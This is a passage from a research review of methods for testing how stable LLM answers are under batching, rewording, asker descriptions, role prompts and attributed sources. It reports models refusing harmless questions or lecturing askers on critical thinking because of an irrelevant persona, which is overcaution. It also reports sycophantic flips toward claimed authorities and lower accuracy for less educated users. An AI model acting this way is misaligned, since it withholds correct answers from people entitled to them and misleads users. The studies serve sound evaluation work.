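Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They ran the same texts through a small Qwen model twice one at a time and once in batches of 32, then compared the most probable next token at 32,640 points. The two unbatched runs never differed. Batching changed the top token at 62 points (0.19%), all where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. In a similar run with bfloat16, a coarser number format that is common in deployed systems, batching changed the top token at 320 points.

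Such low rates still affect many answers, because one changed token can alter everything after it. In a version of the model trained on school mathematics problems, about 0.65% of steps differed and answers averaged 119 tokens. If each token independently has a 0.65% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of 119 changes is 1 − 0.9935¹¹⁹, or about 54%. In the test, 53.8% of answers diverged somewhere, though a diverging answer can still end in the same number.

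Baseline variation can also depend on input length, so a researcher who measures it on short prompts can't assume it will be the same on long ones. In their measurements, batching changed the gap between the two leading scores at about 54% of steps with 256-token inputs, but at none with 512-token inputs, whatever batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, the gap was stable in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. These specific lengths probably don't apply generally, since they come from one small model on one type of graphics processor.

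A researcher can also track token probabilities instead of waiting for the top token to change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does this for eight open models on four types of graphics processor, running each configuration 50 times. Its prompts were exam questions, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities vary with long inputs.

### The repeat-run control

The basic safeguard is to run the original prompt twice and count how many answers change. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a model 100 questions. Twelve answers change when she reruns the identical prompts, and 17 change when she changes the speaker. Without the rerun, she would report that changing the speaker changed 17% of the answers, but only the 5 extra changes are evidence that the speaker matters.

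Even this excess may be luck. *McNemar's test* is a standard way to compare two yes-or-no results for the same set of questions. It leaves out the questions with the same result in both comparisons and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 4 questions changed in both comparisons, then 8 changed only on the rerun and 13 only with the speaker. Tossing a coin 21 times gives a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 about 38% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure, the *p-value*, to be below 5%. It is lowest if all 12 questions that changed on the rerun also changed with the speaker. The split is then 5 to 0, and the p-value is still 6%. With 1,000 questions and a split of 130 to 80, the p-value would be below 0.1%.

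Comparing accuracy would miss nearly all of these changes. If 9 of the 17 go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point. McNemar's test on right and wrong answers compares 9 with 8 and gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. The test is a valid way to check whether one speaker gets more correct answers, but it doesn't test whether the answers change.

For the same reason, researchers need to keep the answers themselves and not only the marks. If a model moves from one wrong option to another, the marks don't change. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question 20 times and is right 8 times, and a program takes the most common of nine answers drawn at random from the 20. Although the marks are identical in both cases, the program is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the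 same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, used a repeat-run control on a real task. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories, with an original prompt and three rewordings, and ran each prompt three times at a low temperature. These are the results for five of the models:

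| Model | Same category in all three runs of the original | Same category for the original and a rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.7% | 94.1% to 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.2% | 90.8% to 92.8% |
| Falcon3 7B | 93.8% | 95.1% to 95.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.8% | 82.7% to 93.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 34.0% | 20.4% to 35.4% |

Falcon3's answers seem to match more often when the prompt is reworded than when the same prompt is repeated, which is almost certainly an artefact. The control requires three runs to match, which happens less often than the two-run match required in the comparison. The control also seems to count badly formatted output as a changed category, since its figure for every model is just below the share of items with readable formatting in all three runs. The comparison read the output more leniently. Both differences make the control look less stable than it should. Qwen and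 Mistral still changed more under rewording than in the control, so those extra changes are probably real. For Falcon3 and Llama 3, the table doesn't show whether rewording changes answers more than repetition does. To be useful, a control needs the same number of runs and the same scoring as the comparison.

When the prompts are sent can also affect the answers. If a researcher sends the mathematician's prompts on a quiet Sunday night and the schoolchild's on Monday morning, the typical batch size changes along with the speaker, and the company may have updated the model in between. Alternating the two versions avoids both problems.

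Counting flips can miss an effect when the decoder samples. In the earlier example of a yes-or-no question that a model answers "no" with probability 0.7, two runs of the same prompt differ with probability 0.42. If a new speaker raises the probability of "no" to 0.85, an answer to the new prompt differs from an answer to the old one with probability 0.36. Changing the speaker therefore produces fewer flips than rerunning the same prompt, even though it moves the probability of "no" by 15 percentage points. To detect the shift, a researcher has to sample both prompts many times and compare the two distributions of answers.

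### Comparing whole distributions

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed such a comparison for free-text answers. It works as follows:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
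3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers. This shows how much the answers vary anyway.
4. Calculate the similarity of every original answer to every altered answer.
5. Measure how far these two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two and is zero if they are identical.
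6. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, repeat the calculation, and do this many times.

If the alteration has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt an answer came from, so the real grouping should look like a random shuffle. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). Shuffling reuses the same 2k answers, so the test needs no more model calls.

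Rauba and colleagues applied the test to a healthcare question with role prompts such as "Act as a doctor". GPT-4's answers shifted significantly for "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for an AI conference), but not for any of the four medical roles. They then varied the prompt's length from 100 to 900 tokens. The table shows how many of the eight roles had a significant effect at each length.

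| Tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles with an effect | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that the effect of a role is harder to detect in longer prompts. The results at the two longest lengths support this, but the shorter lengths show no steady trend. At 600 tokens, three medical roles had an effect and the comedian had none, the opposite of what they expected. The table also summarises 72 tests, of which three or four would be significant by chance if no role had any effect. An effect that is harder to detect also isn't necessarily smaller, because the answers to long prompts may vary more.

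Whether a change in the answers counts as significant also depends on the embedding model. The four medical roles had no significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, which Rauba and colleagues used for most experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. The comedian and the child produced the largest shifts under all three alternatives, so the method seems more useful for ranking prompt changes than for deciding whether a given one matters. An embedding also reflects more than the answer, so a comedian's reply that recommends the same drug as a doctor's may still count as different. Two long replies that differ only by a "not" may count as nearly the same.

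The test can also miss a large change in the answers. Suppose the original prompt gets "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the altered prompt always gets "yes". Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original answer and an altered one. The two sets of similarities are almost identical, so the test will probably not detect the change. Repeating the test with the prompts swapped would catch it, because altered answers always match one another but match original answers only half the time.

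### When the scoring causes the flip

It is easy to tell whether two multiple-choice answers match only when the model answers with a single letter. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the comparison trivial for that reason. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show how far accuracy can fall when models stop answering this way. They gave five small models 500 four-option questions in several versions, one of which asked for reasoning before the answer. Average accuracy was 14.2% on that version, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 79.6% on the others.

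Most of the apparent drop in accuracy came from the scoring program, which read only the first character of each reply, while the replies now began with words such as "The" or "Looking". Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies with a program that searched for phrases like "Final answer:", and accuracy rose to 75.5%. When they instead had the models add a single letter to the end of their own reasoning, accuracy rose to 80.8%. A change of speaker could cause the same error. If the prompt seems to come from a child, a model may explain before it answers, and a first-character scorer would record a changed answer on almost every question.

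Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that rewording alone can have this effect. They tested five small models at temperature zero on their benchmark, PARACONSIST, which has 150 questions with five rewordings each. Where the original prompt specified a bare label, the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. An exact-match scorer, which accepts only the expected text, marks "The tone here is positive" as wrong when the expected text is "positive".

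But misreading doesn't explain everything in this study. When Liu and Meng searched for the label as a whole word anywhere in the reply, they found the correct one in only about 22% of the replies to reworded prompts of this kind. They report that the other 78% or so fell outside the set of permitted answers. The search would still miss a synonym, such as "favourable" for "positive", so some of these replies may have been right. The two figures also add up to about 100%, so the 78% may include replies that named a wrong label.

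Maiti and Chowdhury scored the category and the format separately to distinguish changed answers from formatting failures. Qwen2.5 produced readable output in the requested format for 98.6% of items with the original prompt, but for only about 31% with two of the rewordings. Its category still matched the original at least 94% of the time. A program that needed the correct format would have crashed or wrongly recorded thousands of changed answers.

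Researchers can prevent some of these errors by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, originally recorded 5.5% of answers as wrong both with and without the relevant policy text. Exact matching was rejecting some correct answers, so the developers added explicit options to the affected questions and reran every model. The share was 2.4% in a later version, though it also had more questions. If listing options would change the task, researchers can keep the full replies and count unreadable ones separately from flips.

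### What a null result supports

If a researcher changes the speaker on 60 questions and sees no flips, the true flip rate could plausibly still be as high as 4.9%, or about one answer in twenty. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level, which is close to 3/n. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 questions. These have to be different questions, because rewordings of the same question tend to flip or stay the same together, so ten rewordings each of six questions provide much less information than 60 separate questions.

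A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence when the test is small, because a small test can miss a real difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to be less sensitive to batching and found no loss of accuracy on 160 questions. On 1,319 questions, its accuracy was 2.9 points lower than the comparison model's (McNemar's test, p = 0.023).

An *equivalence test* assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The researcher decides in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin.

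In the invented example, accuracy fell by one point because 9 answers got worse and 8 got better. The standard error of that difference is about √17 / 100, or 4.1 points, so the 90% interval runs from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 5.8. McNemar's test found no difference here, but an equivalence test with a margin of three points would fail. With the same proportions, passing would require about 1,150 questions. Passing would show only that accuracy was stable, since 17% of the answers would have changed. Testing whether flips are stable requires a separate margin, such as no more than two extra flips per 100 questions compared with a rerun.

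Researchers who can't run that many questions can at least report the interval and limit their claim. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of dilemmas such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, tested four models on 262 reworded prompts, with four runs of each. It gives a 95% interval for every change and concludes only that it detected "no statistically reliable shift" under those rewordings. The intervals show how large a shift remains possible. The early null result for role prompts in the number-sequence test was reported without figures, so it doesn't rule out an effect of any particular size.

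## Experiments that change who asks or whom the model speaks as

In the simplest test of the speaker, a researcher changes the description of the person asking, keeps the question the same, and leaves any suggested answer out of the prompt. If the question has one right answer, the facts in the model's reply should not change.

Akpinar and colleagues ran this test on six models. They put a short description of a person in front of each question and compared accuracy with and without it. The questions came from five datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA have questions with short factual answers, PubMedQA has yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, GPQA has expert-level multiple-choice science questions, and TabFact has statements to check against a table. They used two automatic classifiers to remove questions that looked subjective.

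Some of the descriptions fitted the question and some did not. For the question about where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the fitting asker was a trainee chronobiologist researching the pioneers of the field, and the unrelated asker was an aspiring shipbroker. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Dataset | Model | No description | Fitting asker | Unrelated asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
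| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| PubMedQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| PubMedQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GPQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 60.4% | 63.1% |

With an unrelated asker, Sonnet 3's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by nearly 28 points, while the later Sonnet 3.5's fell by half a point. The unrelated asker significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 30 comparisons (six models on five datasets) and never significantly raised it. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. All six models did worse on PubMedQA, including those that were steady on most other datasets. None changed significantly on GPQA, but it had only 439 questions, so the test could easily miss a drop of three or four points.

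The fitting asker raised accuracy significantly in four comparisons and lowered it in two. Some of the gains may come from clues in the descriptions. For example, one of the other askers for the Aschoff question is writing a thesis about German universities, which narrows the answer.

### Refusals and lectures

To find out what went wrong, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the model was right either with no description or with the unrelated asker, but not both. Sonnet 3.5 did most of the labelling, using categories it had developed with one of the researchers. A case could have more than one label.

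| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claimed not to know the answer | 868 |
| Remarked that the question didn't match the asker | 565 |
| Withheld the answer because of the asker's supposed intentions | 229 |
| Refused because the question was irrelevant to the asker | 206 |
| Refused a harmless question because of the asker's traits | 65 |
| Spoke as if it were the asker | 35 |
| Turned to ethical issues in the asker's field | 33 |

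In one case, the prompt described the asker as a skilled safecracker and asked which European country calls its parliament the Vouli. The model apologised and declined to help with safecracking, although it had correctly answered "Greece" when the prompt didn't describe the asker. In another, the prompt described the asker as an orthodontist and asked about a river. The model took the description as its own role and replied that, as an orthodontist, it knew mainly about dentistry.

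The labels suggest that the models often gave no answer rather than a different one. A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong one, because a shipbroker who is told the wrong university has no reason to look elsewhere. But the counts don't show how often an unrelated asker causes a refusal, because the sample contains only cases where correctness changed. Many of those cases probably come from Sonnet 3, which had the largest drops.

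Akpinar and colleagues used the models' default settings and didn't include a repeat-run control, so some of the 2,000 cases may be baseline variation. This is unlikely to explain the large drops in accuracy, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

All of these results come from models given a system message beginning "You are an objective question-answering assistant". In a preliminary test on Claude models, this message generally made accuracy steadier. An unrelated asker changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original value without the message and by 0.3% with it. For Sonnet 3, the change fell only from 89% to 58%. The message is itself a role prompt, so telling the model what role to play partly offset the effect of changing who asks.

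### Sceptical and credulous askers

Sonnet 3.5's answers on SimpleQA looked very stable when the asker was a random stranger, but they were much less stable when the description of the asker included their attitude to evidence. For the Aschoff question, the sceptical asker was a historian who accepts nothing without official university records, and the credulous asker was a casual Wikipedia reader who never checks sources.

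| Dataset | Model | No description | Sceptical asker | Credulous asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6% | 78.3% | 49.4% |
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 3 | 12.2% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% |
| PubMedQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 39.7% | 41.4% |

Sonnet 3 often lectured credulous askers on critical thinking instead of answering. Akpinar and colleagues report that Sonnet 3.5 largely avoided this, and its TriviaQA scores support their claim. On SimpleQA, though, either attitude from the asker roughly halved Sonnet 3.5's accuracy. SimpleQA is much harder for these models, so Sonnet 3.5 may have had lower confidence in its answers and withheld them more often.

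Some of this caution is defensible. The historian effectively set a standard of proof, and a model that can't produce university records might reasonably avoid a definite answer. One could also argue for extra care with a reader who believes everything, but the model gave the same facts to askers who said nothing about themselves, and they might not check sources either.

The asker's rank mattered less. Sonnet 3 scored higher on GPQA when the asker was a senior expert than when the asker was a beginner (37.8% against 33.0%), but lower on SimpleQA (8.4% against 10.4%). Sonnet 3.5's scores did not differ significantly between ranks on any dataset.

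### What equal accuracy guarantees

Akpinar and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Accuracy does limit how many answers could have changed, but the limit is useful only when accuracy is high. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly in one condition and a share *b* in the other, it must answer at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them correctly in both. Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on TriviaQA was 0.928 with no description and 0.923 with an unrelated asker, so it answered at least 85% of the questions correctly in both conditions.

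For the same model on SimpleQA, the sum is 0.315 + 0.314 − 1, which is negative, so the scores don't guarantee that any answer stayed the same. The model could have been right about a completely different set of questions for each asker and given different wrong answers to the questions it missed both times. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.1% on SimpleQA both with no description and with a fitting asker, but every answer could still have changed.

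### Changed facts and changed emphasis

A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the replies directly. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts about each of 15 topics, such as gun control, vaccines and the US trade deficit. They repeated each request as 100 invented people who broadly match the US population. Each prompt opened with a long self-description covering age, sex, home town, job, education, personality and cultural background.

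Banyas and colleagues converted the replies to embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity between replies to different people. The average was 0.856 across all models, with individual models ranging from 0.672 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for xAI's Grok 4. As a control for variation between runs, they had each model answer the same person 100 times on one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food.

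They compared the two conditions by the similarity of the embeddings and by the overlap in named entities, such as agencies and scientific bodies. They calculated the overlap as the number of names in both replies divided by the number in either. If one reply names Congress and the Border Patrol and another names the Border Patrol and the FBI, the overlap is 1/3.

Embeddings were less similar across people than in the control for 20 of the 25 models, and name overlap was lower for 14. In 25 coin tosses, splits at least that uneven occur about 0.4% and 69% of the time, respectively. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the asker mainly changes a reply's emphasis and leaves a stable core of facts. The results fit this conclusion, but name overlap would stay the same if two replies named the same agency and gave different figures.

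The control is also weak because it uses only one person and one topic. If either happened to produce unusually steady replies, changing the asker would seem to have a larger effect than it has. The topic, genetically modified food, scored slightly above average in the main experiment (0.872), and it is unclear whether the researchers compared the control with that topic alone or with all 15.

A lower similarity score can reflect a helpful adjustment or a less useful reply. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler replies with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. This lowered the score, but a good teacher would also simplify an explanation for younger people. Qwen3-Max gave some people (average age 39) a list that began with border enforcement and others (average age 21) a list that began with the border's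 length of 1,954 miles. Both openings are accurate, but a border's length doesn't show whether it is secure, so the second group got a less useful reply.

Banyas and colleagues infer that Qwen3-Max associates age and sex with political views on the border. The model may just have given younger people the kind of fact found in school textbooks.

Because the request is open-ended, two lists of facts about housing costs can differ completely and both be correct. Housing costs had the lowest average similarity of any topic (0.821). The trade deficit, for which the government publishes standard monthly figures, had the highest (0.925). Some low scores were also unrelated to the choice of facts. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score in the study, 0.488 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where several of its replies were empty or invalid.

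### Adapting to the reader without changing the facts

A model can adapt its wording to the reader and still be consistent, as long as its replies could all be true and all answer the question. For example, a shorter answer about a drug is fine if it still mentions the dangerous interaction. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five open models changed the length of their answers and their pronouns when the user stated an identity, but they didn't weaken their safety warnings.

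Simplifying can also damage the content. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers with a basic reading level appropriately got simpler language, but Sonnet 3's accuracy on PubMedQA was also lower for them, at 31.0% compared with 40.8% for advanced readers. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, so a correct answer is no harder to read than a wrong one. The researchers report that the Sonnet models often gave less capable readers wrong answers or steered them to easier material.

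*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a system that removes personal details that don't affect the answer, works out the content, and only then adapts the presentation to the user. The difficult part is deciding which details to remove, since a user's age is irrelevant to where Aschoff studied but can change the right dose of a medicine.

### Role prompts on factual questions

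When a prompt assigns a role, a false answer may only show that the model is following the prompt, as with the medieval astronomer. A model answering as a seven-year-old might reasonably say that 91 is prime, but the same answer from a model playing a mathematician would be a mistake. The number-sequence work used both kinds of role in its GPT-1, GPT-3 and smart-human prompts. Expert roles are a better test of stability on factual questions because a model that plays an expert well should be at least as accurate as it is without the role.

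Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested six models with 12 roles, mostly experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing, and wrote each role at three lengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. In one example from another test, they asked Mistral 7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when given the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

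Expert roles helped with some other tasks. In a test where another model graded replies out of 10, the roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better formatting, tone and attention to the request. They suggest that a role makes a model concentrate on following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts, and they report that models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU. If so, the errors come from a kind of obedience, since the model is adopting an expert's manner, but they are still errors because nobody told the model to give a worse answer.

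This explanation is plausible but unproven. The longest roles reduced MMLU accuracy the most, but they also added the most text, so the loss may partly come from length. Hu and colleagues also saw an apparent effect of length in models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Every role improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not the expertise was relevant, and the researchers credit the extra text for most of the gain. Adding a passage of the same length without a role would help separate the effect of the role from the effect of length.

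The effect of a role also depended on whether it was in the system message or the user's message for Llama, but placement made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

For roles that do call for false answers, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gives a model a human profession, asks where its expertise comes from, and then repeats the test with explicit permission to describe itself truthfully. If permission alone makes the model say that it is an AI, its earlier answer was probably part of the role. One could test arithmetic the same way, by telling the model to keep the voice of a seven-year-old but answer correctly. If it still said that 91 is prime, role-play would no longer explain the error.

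Some questions also have answers that should change with the person, as with moral questionnaires under role-play. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), researchers asked a small model to predict survey opinions and replaced the whole demographic description in the prompt. The predictions hardly changed. On one question, the actual difference between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but the model's prediction changed by only 1.7 points. This model would score well on a consistency test because it ignored information it needed.

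### Names, profiles and memories in real products

Users rarely state their occupation before asking an unrelated question. In a deployed chatbot, information about the user more often comes from a stored name, a profile or notes from earlier conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, took about 1.1 million first messages from real ChatGPT conversations up to January 2024 and used six OpenAI models to generate new replies under different stored names. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

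GPT-4o mini's replies did not differ significantly in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality between male and female names or between names typical of different racial groups. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the replies. This suggests that average quality is similar across these groups, but individual replies could still differ.

Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot that gives women the first reading and men the second is using the name to interpret an ambiguous request. A single pair of replies can't show this, though. If the model chooses each reading half the time whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. They therefore subtracted the reversed cases from the stereotyped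 ones. This serves the same purpose as a repeat-run control, because random variation alone gives a difference of zero on average.

For the newer models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random English chats. The rate was highest for open-ended requests such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The wording of a request could matter as much as the name. Changing "5" to "some" in the ECE request gave both names the same mix of replies.

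The study also provides some support for Bartsch and colleagues' suspicion that later training makes a model answer more like a single speaker. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for Melissa and one about chromosomes for Anthony. The finished model gave both the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and several tasks, stereotype rates were about 3 to 12 times smaller after this training. But these rates measure bias, and a model could become less biased without becoming more consistent in other ways.

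A first name at most hints at what a description can state outright, so results for names don't establish that the laboratory results exaggerate the problem. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) put short biographies before science questions and questions about common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. According to Eloundou and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. The source of a name also matters, with stereotype rates about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile written by the user.

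Products that store more than a name may therefore behave more like the laboratory tests. In simulations from *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), adding more of a user's history to the prompt substantially lowered scores on factual questions. Simulated students also learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from a standard one. Adding history also lengthens the prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of information about the user.

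Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. Their remedy, which has the model identify which memories are relevant to the request before using them, fixed 80% of a set of bad replies from a large commercial assistant. Because the set contained only bad replies, it can't be used to estimate how often the assistant's users get one.

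## Experiments that change who is said to hold an answer

To measure how the holder of an answer affects a model's response, researchers keep the claim fixed and change only the person or thing that the prompt names as its source. In "My teacher says that 91 is prime", for example, they would change only "My teacher". These experiments produce some of the largest speaker effects in the literature, but not every changed answer is a mistake, because the named source can be evidence about whether the claim is true.

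Much of this research is about *sycophancy*, which means moving an answer towards the user's stated view without a good reason. It is a speaker effect, since two users with opposite beliefs can get opposite answers to the same question. But an experiment that only adds "I think the answer is X" can't show that the answer changed because the user held that view. The model might adopt X no matter who proposed it, and testing this requires a version of the prompt that attributes X to someone else.

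### A verified source and a confident user

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two options and asked for a short sentence in reply. One version of the prompt contained only the question, such as how many ribs humans have. A second version began "Note: According to the verified source, the answer is 24", and a third had the same note with the wrong number, 22. They counted a flip only if the model answered correctly without a note and then gave the wrong answer in the note. OLMo-3.1, an open model, flipped on the rib question.

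For the comparison with the user, the prompt said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. The last column compares how much each claim raised the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong with no note | Right answers flipped by the source | User's effect relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% | 85% as large |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% | 26% as large |
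| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% | Similar |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% | 75% as large |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% | 19% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% | Slightly negative |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% | 1% as large |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

One sentence attributed to a "verified source" flipped 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, where baseline variation is unlikely to explain so many flips. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. The scoring program could parse only about 77% of its replies, but its flip rate would be at most about a quarter even if every unparsed reply contained a flip.

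Two of the flip rates don't fit the other published figures. With the misleading note, OLMo-2 was wrong on 66.0% of all questions and Qwen3.5 on 50.3%. If the answers that were wrong without the note stayed wrong with it, the flip rates should be about 58% and 34%. The published flip rates cover only questions with readable answers in all three versions, which may account for part of the gap. For the other models, the figures agree to within four percentage points.

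GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 almost completely ignored a user who claimed to be an expert, but followed the source on a large share of questions. A test that used only the user's claim would have shown no sycophancy in either model. OLMo-2 reacted about equally to the user and the source. Kumar and Chopra suggest that developers have trained models not to defer to users without making them more careful about sources. This is plausible, but they can't see how the commercial models were trained.

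The comparison changes more than who holds the answer, because the source's note comes before the question and the user's claim after it, and "verified" is stronger than "pretty sure". In a further test on three open models, Kumar and Chopra used sentences that were identical except for a label, either "The speaker is a verified expert source" or "The speaker is the user". The source still had more influence, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 34 for OLMo-3.1 and 50 for GPT-OSS, based on the probabilities the models gave to the two answers. Position and phrasing therefore can't explain the whole difference. However, the label changes both who is speaking and whether they have credentials, since only the source is described as a verified expert.

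Stronger wording changed more answers. In all five open models, a hedged note ("One source suggests the answer might be X") caused the fewest flips, and a note citing a verified source caused the most. Gemma 4 gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with the hedged note, 21% with "It is strongly suggested", and 67% with the most authoritative wording. Qwen3.5 correctly put the French kings Louis IV and Louis V in the 10th century until the note cited a verified source for the 11th. Every note named the same wrong answer, so mentioning it was not enough to cause most of the flips.

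### The same claim in a different part of the chat

Kumar and Chopra also moved the endorsement to the system message, or to a block that looked like a document from a search, and compared both placements with a note beside the question. The table shows how often four open models gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Note beside the question | System message | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
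| GPT-OSS | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

A claim in the system message had less influence than the same claim beside the question, even though the system message has the highest authority in a chat. That authority concerns which instructions the model should follow, not which facts are true, which may explain the result. The claim's distance from the question could also explain it. The order of the last two columns varies by model, and for OLMo-2, which had only 47 test questions, they differ by two questions.

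The comparison between placements is more informative than the individual percentages, which are a poor guide to how often each placement misleads a model in general. With a note beside the question, Qwen3.5 was wrong 85% of the time in this experiment and 50% of the time in the main one, so the choice of questions or the scoring must matter a great deal.

Chat models also receive answers from tools, whose output has its own role in the chat. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the effect of this role on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and had a lookup tool return a wrong answer. In another condition, the user only reported that the tool had returned it. Most of the models followed the user's report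 nearly as often as the tool's own output. Both had more influence than the user's unsupported opinion, so the apparent evidence seems to matter more than the role it appears in. This is a security concern because anyone can type that a tool returned something.

### Friends, experts and other AIs

Outside sources differ in how much influence they have. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions with a right or wrong claim attached. The prompts attributed the claim to sources such as the user, a friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT. Seo and colleagues used greedy decoding and got identical outputs when they ran a sample of 268 questions five times, so baseline variation is not a concern.

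A wrong claim attributed to an unnamed expert lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points, from about 57%. Of the outside sources, ChatGPT had the least influence. Whether users said "I am an expert in this area" or "I am not an expert in this area" changed accuracy by at most two points, although a claim accompanied by either statement did change answers. How users worded their confidence had more effect, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive phrase for both right and wrong claims.

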